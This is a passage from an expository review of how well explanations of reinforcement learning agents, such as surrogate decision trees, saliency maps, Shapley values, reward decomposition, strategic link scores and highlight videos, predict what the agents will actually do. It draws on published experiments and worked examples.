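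### A surrogate that agrees nine times in ten and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues also constructed an example in which ranking two surrogates by fidelity puts them in the wrong order. The example works for runs of any length and can be illustrated with a run of at most 30 steps.

Suppose an agent starts at state 0 in a row of 19 states numbered from −9 to 9. It can move left or right, and from state −8 it can also move down to a goal worth 30 points. The right end of the row, state 9, is worth slightly less, say 29.5, and the left end is worth nothing. The run ends when the agent leaves the goal or either end. The agent follows the best policy, which is to go left eight times and then down.

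One surrogate always goes left, passing through the ten states from 0 to −9. It makes the agent's choice in all of them except −8, where it walks past the goal. The other always goes right, passing through the ten states from 0 to 9. It differs from the agent in every state except the last, where only one action is available.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| States where it disagrees with the agent | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
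| Reward (the agent earns 30) | 0 | 29.5 |
| States that the agent's run also contains | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The contrast is greater in a longer row. With 99 states on each side of the start, the surrogate that always goes left agrees with the agent 99% of the time but still earns no reward.

This happens because some disagreements lose far more points than others. Eight of the nine wrong moves to the right lose nothing, because the agent could still turn round and reach the goal in time. The ninth, from state 8 to state 9, loses half a point, while the single wrong move to the left loses all 30.

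This result doesn't require covariate shift. The table already counts disagreements in the states each surrogate reaches, so testing there instead of in the agent's states would not correct the ranking. The ranking is the same on the agent's nine states, with one disagreement for the first surrogate and nine for the second. Fidelity is misleading here because it counts every state equally, although mistakes matter more in some states than in others.

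Weighting errors by how much reward they lose ranks the surrogates correctly, at least by reward. Bastani and colleagues call the surrogate that always goes right the better policy, which makes sense because they want a tree that people can verify and use in place of the network. But someone who used that surrogate to predict what the agent will do would get the reward to within half a point and the wrong position at every step after the start. The surrogate that always goes left gives the right position for eight moves and then the wrong outcome.

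### When lower error brings less reward

Constructed examples show what can happen but not how often. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) measured fidelity and reward separately on nine simulated control tasks. Their method, also called ORCAID, is for agents with continuous actions, such as motor torques. It grows a tree whose branches test weighted sums of several features, puts a linear formula for the action in each leaf, and merges neighbouring leaves that behave alike. They compared it with ordinary decision trees and two rule-learning programs, Cubist and RuleFit, and used a DAgger loop with every method.

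For each task, they trained three agents and fitted each type of surrogate three times to each agent, so every result is an average of nine runs. They ran every surrogate for 1,000 episodes. They measured fidelity by the mean squared error between the surrogate's actions and the agent's, where lower is better, and expressed the surrogate's reward as a share of the agent's.

The table gives the results for two tasks. In the double pendulum task, a cart has to balance two poles joined end to end. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards.

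| Task | Surrogate | Error (thousandths) | Share of the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | ORCAID | 12 | 103% |
| Double pendulum | Cubist | 12 | 69% |
| Double pendulum | Decision tree | 42 | 5% |
| Double pendulum | RuleFit | 43 | 7% |
| Hopper | Cubist | 46 | 86% |
| Hopper | ORCAID | 51 | 89% |
| Hopper | Decision tree | 56 | 17% |
| Hopper | RuleFit | 77 | 85% |

On the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist have the same error, but Cubist gets only about two thirds as much reward. On the hopper, the decision tree copies the agent's actions more closely than RuleFit does but gets a fifth as much reward. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues conclude that lower error does not necessarily mean better performance, because small deviations can compound over a run and change the trajectory. They suggest the double pendulum is especially sensitive because slight changes in the action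 strongly affect its stability.

Cubist's results on that task also varied widely between runs. Its standard error over the nine runs is 14 percentage points, compared with 1 for ORCAID. Presumably some Cubist surrogates kept the poles up most of the time and others soon dropped them, although their errors were much the same.

Making a surrogate more faithful can even lower its reward. On the single-pole task, Cubist with one rule had an error of 17 and earned 101% of the agent's reward. With two rules, its error fell to 12, but its reward fell to 63%. With ten rules, its error was 7 and its reward was back to 98%. The standard errors on these rewards are between 5 and 9 points, so the dip is unlikely to be due to chance.

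A surrogate's error still helps predict its performance, because a very poor copy will usually perform badly. On the mountain car task, in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley, the researchers let an ordinary decision tree grow from one level to five, and its error fell from 109 to 20 while its reward rose from 15% to 99%. Among fairly good copies, though, error is a weak guide to which will perform well over a run.

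A perfect copy of the agent would earn 100%, so if ORCAID's surrogate reliably earns 103%, it must act differently from the agent somewhere. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did not compare paths, so the result doesn't show how different the runs were.

### When surrogates tuned for reward stop resembling the agent

If every action in a state leads to the same reward, VIPER gives that state zero weight and never samples it, so the tree can choose any action there. Suppose the delivery robot always passes a pillar on the left, although passing on the right would be just as quick. The training samples don't show which side the robot takes, so the tree may well pass on the right. This does no harm to a company that wants to replace the robot's controller, but it misleads a colleague who reads the tree to decide where to stand.

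Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods optimize for reward, with no explicit term for resemblance to the agent, so the trees they produce can differ from the agent and fail to explain it. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the surrogate departs from the agent. After each round, it keeps the new surrogate only if it scores higher than the old one on this penalized reward.

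One test used battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with each kind of surrogate trained ten times. With three soldiers on each side, VIPER's trees won 78% of battles and matched 66% of the agent's actions. DAgger's trees won 77% and matched 72%. FIPE's won 88% and matched 89%.

VIPER won about as often as DAgger and resembled the agent less, which fits the criticism. But reward weighting can explain only part of the gap, because DAgger doesn't use it and still fell 17 points short of FIPE. FIPE's higher win rate also suggests that resemblance and reward don't have to conflict.

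With eight soldiers on each side, fidelity no longer distinguished the surrogates. Every method agreed with the agent on between 76.5% and 79.1% of actions, yet win rates ranged from 0.7% for VIPER's trees, which were tuned for reward, to 79% for a FIPE surrogate that used a support vector machine, a model that draws boundaries between actions. The agreement rates of those two surrogates differed by less than half a percentage point. Liu and colleagues attribute VIPER's low win rate to its sampling, which discards many states that matter in a complicated battle.

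A surrogate that agrees with an agent on actions may still follow a different path. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) measured this directly by having trees of at most 80 nodes play Pong and comparing the states each tree visited with those the agent visited. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are the same. Their own tree scored about as well as VIPER's, but its distance from the agent was 0.087, compared with 0.345 for VIPER's. Two trees with nearly the same score can therefore play noticeably differently, which a comparison of rewards would not have revealed.

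They also object to how VIPER collects data. Its training set includes states that a half-trained tree reaches, and these shape the final tree even if the agent would never encounter them. Their method, Dpic, therefore learns only from the agent's own runs. It considers how much worse each possible action would be, whereas VIPER treats all wrong actions in a state alike. Dpic also needs to penalize any disagreement with the agent's choice of action, because otherwise a small tree departs from the agent so much that the recorded states no longer represent the states the tree reaches.

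### How much training on the surrogate's own states repairs

Many of the failures above involve surrogates already trained on states they reached themselves. Without that training, the results can be much worse. In Li and colleagues' Pong experiment, a version of VIPER trained only on the agent's runs had equivalent fidelity but scored −7.6 instead of 21. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues removed the DAgger loop from ORCAID on two tasks. On the swimmer, a simulated robot that moves by bending its joints, the reward of a two-level tree fell from 90% of the agent's to 72%, and adding a third level raised it only to 73%. On the pendulum, a simpler task, removing the loop made no difference.

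A poor result from a surrogate trained only on recorded runs is therefore weak evidence against surrogates in general, because someone with the right access can often train a better one. Dpic's score shows that even the agent's own runs can sometimes be enough if the method uses the cost of each action.

However, training a surrogate this way requires an environment for it to act in and a way to query the agent for its action in any state that comes up. VIPER's Pong tree took 80 rounds of ten games each, with a label from the agent at every step. This is easy in a simulated game but much harder for a robot that exists only as hardware, or for an agent whose owner releases only logs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that without such queries their surrogates risk drifting away from the agent.

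Even with unlimited queries, the teacher's answers may vary in quality. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) shows this in a simulated navigation task where the teacher and student initially head for different targets. The teacher's guidance is reliable near its own usual path and noisier further away. Noisy guidance is bad advice for a student meant to score well, but if the surrogate is meant to explain the teacher, even a foolish action is the correct label, because the teacher would really take it. Erratic labels are still hard for a small decision tree to fit, and the branches it uses on them leave fewer for other states.

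The shortage of branches is itself a problem. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared VIPER with a method that searches for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward, without imitating anything. This method needs a complete description of the environment. With trees of at most eight leaves and two hours of computing, it matched or beat VIPER on 11 of 13 tasks.

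One of the larger gaps was on a 12-by-12 frozen lake, where the agent has to reach a goal on slippery ice without falling into holes. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's trees scored 0.19 and the directly optimised ones 0.68. The policy that VIPER copied often passes through the right-hand side of the lake. VIPER's tree used some of its leaves on that area, although an agent following the tree never went there. Too few leaves were left to steer the agent around the holes on the left-hand side, where it did go.

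Vos and Verwer regard those leaves as wasted, which is true if the tree only has to earn reward. But the leaves are useful for explaining the original policy, because that policy does visit the right-hand side and a reader may want to know how it acts there. The directly optimised tree earns more reward, but it isn't a copy of the policy, so a reader can't learn about the agent from it. When a tree is too small to copy the whole policy, its author has to choose whether it should describe how the agent acts in the states the agent visits or perform well in the states the tree itself visits.

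A large enough decision tree can reproduce an agent's policy exactly, so it takes the same actions, follows the same path and earns the same reward in the original environment. Vos and Verwer also used a program called dtcontrol to grow such a tree. On a small three-dimensional navigation task, the tree needed 68 decision nodes, which Vos and Verwer consider very hard for people to understand. A tree with seven decision nodes followed a simpler policy and earned just as much.

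Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that a decision tree fitted to an existing agent can be arbitrarily worse than that agent. Their method, CUSTARD, avoids the need for a copy by training an agent whose policy is equivalent to a tree from the start. Before each action, the agent can check whether particular features are above particular values. Each check slightly reduces its reward, and its choices may depend only on the results. A neural network can learn such a policy, which a simple procedure then converts into a tree that matches the agent exactly in every state. The method helps people who are about to train an agent and can accept one that follows a tree, but not those who have to explain an agent that already exists.

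### What a surrogate's author should report

Researchers who offer a surrogate as a guide to an agent's behaviour should report rollout comparisons as well as average agreement. Agreement is more useful when measured both on the states the agent visits and on those the surrogate visits. The delivery robot's surrogate that drives in the left lane agrees with the robot on 90% of the states the robot visits. If the robot would steer back to the middle from every cell of the left lane, the surrogate never agrees with it on the surrogate's own run. A large difference between the two figures suggests covariate shift.

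Authors should report the average reward with its spread over repeated fits, since Cubist's 69% on the double pendulum would otherwise look like a steady, moderate loss. If the agent has a Q-function, they can also add up the expected reward lost at each disagreement, which separates harmless differences from fatal ones.

Comparing paths takes more care. The most direct test is to start the agent and the surrogate in the same state, with the same chance events, and record when they diverge and how far apart they are at later steps. Over many runs, a distance such as the one Li and colleagues used can summarise the difference between the states the agent and the surrogate visit. This distance should cover the features that readers will want to forecast. A measure based only on how far the delivery robot has travelled along the corridor would miss its change of lane.

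The choice of starting states matters as much as the number of runs. In the simplified Pong game, ordinary rollouts missed the losing start near the edge of the screen, and only an exhaustive check found it. Bastani and colleagues then repaired the tree by adding a node at the top, and proved that the new tree never loses from any of the starts they considered. The proof does not cover the network the tree came from, and they could not tell whether that network would fail from some other start.

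## Do saliency maps and feature attributions show what an agent will do?

Researchers can test a surrogate by letting it act on its own and comparing its run with the agent's. Saliency maps and Shapley values can't be tested this way because they produce no actions. A reader first has to turn the scores into a claim about behaviour, such as "this agent keeps away from nearby enemies". Researchers can then change the situation and see whether the claim holds, or ask people to predict the agent's behaviour with and without the explanation.

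### Changing the game to test the map

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers had interpreted saliency maps of game-playing agents. Among 90 papers that cited one of four saliency methods, they found 11 that made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Every claim treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. In one of these cases, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised its route placed an extra pellet beside the route. As they expected, the agent carried on without eating the pellet. Other claims were hard to test. For example, it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that an agent in a submarine game had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

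Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own with three kinds of map. Jacobian maps use the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel. Perturbation maps use blurring, as the delivery robot's saliency map did. Object maps paint over a whole object, such as an enemy, and record the change in Q-values. All three use only the picture, and a blurred or painted-over picture may not match any state the game can produce. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game itself, using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers move objects and draws the new screen as usual.

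The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a popular account, agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, and the maps do light up around a tunnel once it forms. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. But the tunnel became dimmer when the researchers shifted the bricks left and brighter when they shifted them right. The pattern also didn't hold when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The brightness seemed to depend on the location as much as on the tunnel.

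The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, so the agent depended on the score. But the brightness of the score stayed close to its original pattern. For all three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was below 0.3. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they gave almost no indication of how much a particular change would reduce the agent's reward.

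The third claim was that enemies light up as they come closer because the agent has learned to avoid them. If so, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness should be clearly negative. With object maps, it ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies, and when the researchers moved the enemies themselves, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero. Perturbation maps seemed to fit the claim better at first, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 in the recorded frames, but these ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 when the researchers moved the enemies.

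These tests cover only two games and one training method. The tunnel and enemy tests also measured the maps, not how the agent played, so the agent might aim at tunnels everywhere even though its maps vary from place to place. Defenders of saliency maps could also fairly object that a mirrored wall of bricks is an unfamiliar state, where nobody should expect the usual response. But they would then be accepting that a map describes the agent only near the state it came from. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing those by experiment.

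*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common alternative test. Researchers remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. They count a larger fall as higher fidelity. An explanation that marks the score in Amidar as critical would probably pass, since tampering with the score reduced the reward. Passing would show that the agent needs the score, but not what the agent will do when the score takes a new value.

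Current work still scores explanations one step at a time. *ReShap* (2026), for example, evaluates interpretable surrogates of agents in Atari games and a lunar-landing task by their average agreement with the agents' actions.

### Cues that usually occur together

An attribution can be right in familiar states and mislead elsewhere when two features nearly always occur together. Suppose every trolley in the delivery robot's corridor carries a flashing light. One version of the robot waits whenever it detects an obstacle, and another waits whenever it sees a flashing light. Both act identically in all the recorded states. But if somebody leaves an unlit box on the floor, the first version waits and the second drives into it.

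Whether Shapley values can tell the robots apart depends on how the method fills in a missing feature. Beechey and colleagues mainly average over the states the agent visits that match the features still known. Knowing about the light is then as good as knowing about the obstacle. The alternative is to draw the missing feature at random from all visited states, ignoring what the other feature shows. For a moment when the robot waits at a lit trolley, the two methods give these scores:

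| The robot's rule | Missing feature filled in from matching states | Missing feature drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wait if there is an obstacle | Obstacle 0.25, light 0.25 | Obstacle 0.5, light 0 |
| Wait if there is a flashing light | Obstacle 0.25, light 0.25 | Obstacle 0, light 0.5 |

The first method gives the safe robot and the dangerous one the same explanation, and its scores correctly show how much each feature reveals about the robot's action in the states it visits. The second method distinguishes the robots by testing what the policy would do with a light but no trolley, or a trolley but no light. Beechey and colleagues object that such combinations may not correspond to any valid state, so the policy's outputs for them are hard to interpret. That is a good reason to avoid these combinations when describing ordinary runs, but they are necessary for finding out what the robot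 does when one feature appears without the other.

Learned policies do pick up misleading cues of this kind. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to copy a driver by behaviour cloning. Its training images include a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The copy learns to brake when the indicator is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the indicator comes on only after the car starts to brake, so the copy fails to brake when it should. If the copy were used as a surrogate for the driver, an explanation based on it would be wrong about why the driver brakes, despite the copy's high fidelity.

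De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The copies had almost no error on held-out expert data, whether or not they saw the previous action. When they acted on their own, those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the copy that saw the previous action had lower error on held-out data but earned less reward.

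The same pattern appears in another group's results from a realistic driving simulator. An imitator that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 compared with 0.99. But it scored 145 on distance driven, compared with 269, and needed more than twice as many interventions.

Recordings alone may not reveal which cue matters. In the mountain car task, the expert's action depends on two features of the state. These carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about that action, while the previous action, which is irrelevant, carried 0.65. Ranking the three by association would therefore place the irrelevant cue above a real cause. De Haan and colleagues also measured how much information each one adds once the preceding state and action are known. All three added less than 0.03 bits, so the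 standard method for discovering causes from recordings would have excluded the real causes too.

An intervention can settle the question, since switching the brake indicator on by hand would show that the driver doesn't respond to it. De Haan and colleagues automated a version of this test. They trained one network that can act on any subset of the input features, then ran it with different subsets to find the one that earned the most reward. On mountain car and the hopper, the search identified the true causes in tens of runs. In Pong, it treated the ball and paddles as causes and the added symbol as irrelevant.

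Spencer and colleagues disagree, attributing these failures to limited data rather than to mistaken causes. The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right, but under either one, a cue can predict the recorded actions well and still fail in the states the copy reaches.

Saliency maps can also reveal that an agent relies on a bad cue. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), non-experts watched videos of two Breakout agents, one of which had overfitted to "hint pixels", small dots on the screen. From the plain videos, 67.7% thought this agent relied mainly on the ball. After seeing the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% said it was attending to the hint pixels, and participants generally switched to rating the other agent as more robust. The maps helped participants judge how the agents played overall, but participants did not have to predict what the overfitted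 agent would do without the dots.

### Explaining the reward instead of the action

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* cites work that applies explanation methods to agents controlling traffic signals, factory production and power grids in emergencies. According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier work with Shapley values often left it unclear whether the scores explained the agent's actions, the rewards that followed, or an estimate of those rewards. Their method calculates separate scores for each.

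One method explains the reward from a given state by hiding features in that state only. In a road-sign example, a vehicle loses one point per move and earns ten for reaching its destination. At the first junction, the sign's direction and distance both score 0 because the two routes are equally long. At the second, turning left reaches the destination for 9 points, and turning right leaves the map for −1. If the vehicle relies only on the direction, hiding it makes the vehicle turn at random and earn 4 points on average. The direction therefore scores 9 − 4 = 5 and the distance scores 0. If the vehicle can use either piece of information, each scores 2.5.

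Unlike an explanation of the action, these scores show that misreading the sign would worsen the outcome at the second junction but not at the first. But they don't describe the route. The direction scores 0 at the first junction even though it determines which road the vehicle takes, so the score doesn't help someone who wants to know where to wait for the vehicle. The scores also don't show what would happen if a dirty camera hid the direction at every junction.

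Beechey and colleagues suggest estimating the rewards with standard methods such as repeated rollouts. Anyone who can run these rollouts can also watch where the agent goes.

*Reward decomposition* divides the expected reward by type instead of by input feature. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each type, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies, and chooses the action with the highest total. A bar chart shows the expected reward of each type for each action. Although the chart explains only one decision, each bar estimates how much of that reward the agent will collect over the rest of the run. The agent uses these same estimates to choose its action, so the chart doesn't depend on a separate model that might be unfaithful to the agent.

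### Predicting a single action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition in an experiment with 124 people who had no background in AI. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward-decomposition bars, or both. At each decision, participants predicted the agent's choice and then saw the actual choice with their group's explanation, if any, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

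People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Some of the participants' observations were about longer stretches of play. Ten of the 15 people who realised that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps. All eight people who noticed that the agent overestimated the risk of harming its own side had seen reward bars.

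These better descriptions didn't lead to consistently better predictions. No group was the most accurate overall, and accuracy didn't improve during the session. At two decision points, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than chance. At three others, the people with both explanations did worst and those with no explanation did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At four more points, at least three quarters of the people without any explanation were right, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy.

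*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced object saliency maps, also found that overall the maps helped participants predict what a Pacman agent would do no more than plain screenshots did. Participants could, however, match the maps to the right scenes. Results varied greatly between scenes, and the paper suggests identifying which scenes need an explanation.

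In contrast, the explanations in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* greatly raised the odds of a correct prediction. The method fits a decision tree to the agent with DAgger, finds the rules that lead to the current action, and has a language model put them into words. The 29 participants predicted one action at a time in a simulated rescue mission, where a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. Participants did about as well with these explanations as with ones written by a human expert. However, they couldn't reliably recognise false statements in the explanations.

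In the same paper, GPT-4, by now an old model, also predicted the agent's next action from explanations it had written itself, with 20 cases for each type of situation. One agent always cleared rubble as soon as it found any. When this agent was still some way from its current goal, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time. When the current action would complete the goal, GPT-4 was right only 40% of the time, compared with 65% when it had no information about the agent's behaviour. The rules cover only the reasons for the current action, so they give little information about what the agent will do once that action has achieved its goal.

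The same rules were very useful when two possible strategies had the same current action but different next actions. A second agent explored every room before clearing any rubble, whereas GPT-4 tended to predict that agents would clear rubble first. In these ambiguous cases, GPT-4 predicted the agent's next action correctly 90% of the time with the tree's rules, 30% with no information about the agent's behaviour, and 5% with examples of its states and actions instead of the rules.

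### Predicting routes, tasks and priorities

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, asked 81 people whether an agent would go up or down to reach a goal in a grid with dangerous objects. That single choice determined the route that followed. Their method trains extra models alongside the agent to estimate how strongly each source of reward or danger affects each state. When a user asks why the agent didn't go the other way, the program simulates both routes and compares these influences. A typical explanation is that going down would take the agent through regions affected by the dangerous blue obstacles, so going up seems safer.

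The researchers arranged the first of three rounds so that everyone guessed wrong and had something to learn from the explanation. In the next two rounds, 86% of the people who had seen these explanations were right both times, compared with 67% of those who saw the average expected reward of each route, 63% of those who saw a map of expected rewards, and 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between 86% and 55% was statistically significant, and each group had about 20 people. The result is still encouraging for explanations that describe what lies along a route. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked how well the extra models reflect the agent. Together, these models predicted its action in 72% of cases, and in over 90% where the influences were strongest.

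*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested how well people could predict what a whole team would do. In one part, participants saw a map on which a task had failed, with an explanation of the conditions the team hadn't met, and then predicted what would happen on a second map. The explanations improved their predictions of whether tasks would happen, and which ones, compared with a baseline that described each agent separately. The paper suggests that the explanations helped by showing how the agents' tasks depended on each other and which events were uncertain. Participants were therefore predicting more than a single action, using explanations that covered more than a single decision.

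*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies of whether people could identify an agent's priorities, such as whether it put driving fast ahead of changing lanes. The first study had 127 participants and used a simulated motorway, and the second had 159 and used Pacman. Participants were not asked to predict single actions or sequences of actions, though knowing an agent's priorities should help people forecast its general course.

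Each participant saw either the situations in which the agent's choice mattered most or a random sample, with or without reward bars. The bars improved people's answers in both studies. Selecting the important situations helped only in Pacman, and combining the two gave no significant improvement overall. The combination did seem to help when an agent's priorities were nearly equal. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and 55% of people with both aids ranked these correctly, compared with 44% of those who saw bars and random situations and 26% of those who saw important situations without bars. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well because they show almost exactly what participants had to find out.

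Saliency maps had been less successful in a 2021 study by Huber and colleagues, which added them to policy summaries, or selections of an agent's behaviour in important situations. According to Septon and colleagues, the maps added little to people's understanding of the agents. People may have found it hard to follow the highlighted areas in moving video, which is why the 2022 studies showed the reward bars with still images. A map also shows which parts of the screen affect a decision but not how, whereas a reward bar shows what the agent expects to gain or lose. People who saw the bars gave better answers than the others, but they weren't consistently more confident or satisfied.

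## What do explanations of single decisions leave out even when they are accurate?

Explanations of single steps can mislead even when every explanation is correct and the agent stays in familiar states, because decisions can depend on each other. Suppose an agent crossing a maze leaves the direct path to pick up a key. A saliency map may correctly highlight the key, and a surrogate model may correctly give the rule "if a key is nearby, fetch it". Neither shows that the detour is worthwhile only because the key opens a door several moves later.

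### Actions that make sense only because of later ones

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, measure this kind of dependence with a *strategic link score*. They compare two policies from the same planner, the procedure that works out what the agent should do. For the first policy, the planner chooses freely. For the second, it may not use one particular later action (the pay-off), and it knows this from the start. The score is the resulting drop in the probability of an earlier action (the set-up):

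score = π(a | s) − π′(a | s),

where a is the earlier action, s is the state in which the agent takes it, π is the free policy and π′ is the policy under the ban. A score of 1 means that the agent always takes the earlier action when the later one is available and never when it isn't. A score of 0 means that the ban makes no difference.

Their smallest example has two states, S1 and S2, and two actions, A1 and A2. The agent starts in S1 and acts twice. Choosing A1 in S1 keeps it there, and choosing A2 moves it to S2. Two planners, α and β, face this same environment but receive different rewards:

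| Choice | Reward for planner α | Reward for planner β |
|---|---|---|
| A1 in S1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 in S1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A1 in S2 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 in S2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Both planners choose A2 twice and earn 3 in total. Now suppose that A2 is no longer available in S2. Planner α would earn 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 by starting with A2, but it can earn 2 by staying in S1 and choosing A1 twice, so it drops its first action and the score is 1 − 0 = 1. Planner β would earn 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 by starting with A2, which is more than the 2 from choosing A1 twice, so it keeps its first action and the score is 1 − 1 = 0.

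These planners choose the same action in every state, so any explanation based on the policy alone, such as a saliency map, a Shapley value for the action or a decision tree, must be the same for both. Their recorded runs are also identical. Finding the difference requires knowing the rewards or seeing what each planner does when an action is unavailable.

The same limit applies to some methods that look beyond single decisions. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) argue that people need to know an action's purpose within a trajectory, not just the reasons for an isolated decision. They use observed states and actions to build a graph of what the agent does and what follows, then estimate how strongly the agent is pursuing each goal that a user proposes. This can be useful when people outside the developer can't see the agent's reward function.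 But planners α and β would produce the same graph, and so the same estimates.

How much a link score helps with a forecast depends on whether the agent can replan. If the maze door jams and the agent makes a new plan, a high score correctly predicts that it will leave the key alone. A neural network frozen after training may well fetch the key anyway and end up at a door it can't open. The score then describes what the network would have learned if the door had been jammed during training, not what it will do now.

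Hüyük and Doshi-Velez tested the score in a maze of this kind, where the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the target. They computed the score for each pair of decisions in the agent's most likely run. The first two moves, towards the key, were strongly linked to the ninth, through the door. When the door was blocked, the planner no longer fetched the key, but it still did when an unrelated move was blocked. In a maze with two keys and two shortcuts, each key was linked only to its own door. When a single door needed both keys, the decisions to pick up the keys were also linked to each other, because one key was useless without the other.

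Dependence also makes it risky to follow only part of a recommendation. Someone who always chooses A1 earns 2. Suppose an adviser correctly recommends A2 in both states, but the person follows the advice only in S1. They then earn 2.5 with planner β's rewards, which is still an improvement, but 1.5 with planner α's, which is less than if they had ignored the advice.

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez tested this on a larger scale in 100 generated environments where shortcuts became available only after certain preparations, each carrying a small penalty. A simulated decision-maker used any available shortcut but made no preparations unless advised to. When it could pick freely from the recommendations, its worst result tended to be worse than with no advice. Requiring it to accept all the recommendations or none was safe, but helped much only if it accepted many changes. Grouping the recommendations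 by their link scores was safe and also worked when it would make only a few changes.

The score doesn't require access to an agent's internals if an experimenter can block its actions. In a traffic simulator, drivers could leave a main road for a longer but faster highway at any of ten junctions. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez closed the main road at the last junction. The drivers as a group would have done best to leave at the first junction, but the largest change before the closure came at the ninth, where the share staying on the main road fell by 25 percentage points. The drivers were therefore planning only a short way ahead.

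The score covers only pairs of decisions, so it can miss dependencies among three or more. If a key opens either of two equally good doors, the key is still worth fetching when one door is blocked. The key's score with each door is therefore zero, even though the key would be useless if both doors were blocked.

People often mention such dependencies when they explain an agent's behaviour. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of what the agents did. These mostly mentioned a future action that depended on the current one, such as training soldiers in order to attack. The paper's method generates explanations of the form "A enables B, and B causes C". In a study with 90 people, it did better than two alternatives on tests that included predicting what the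 agent would do.

### Clips chosen to summarise a policy

Another approach is to show people parts of the agent's runs. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that uses the agent's policy, its Q-values and a simulator to produce a short video. It looks for states where the choice of action matters most, and defines the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

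where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, this is the same quantity that VIPER uses to decide which states to train on. In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each, with ten of those steps after the important moment. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids filling the video with near-identical scenes by comparing each new clip with the most similar one already chosen.

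Amir and Amir tested the videos with three Pacman agents that scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched clips of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. Among 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved the odds further for the two weaker agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart. Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025). But choosing the better of two agents is easier than predicting what either will do, and they left tests of prediction to future work.

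A summary shows only the moments that a person or rule selected. The clips from the start of play were accurate recordings, but they were particularly misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst. Participants often described the best agent as reckless, so Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early on. Viewers may also not realise what a summary leaves out. When participants compared the middle agent with the best one, they were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but equally confident with both.

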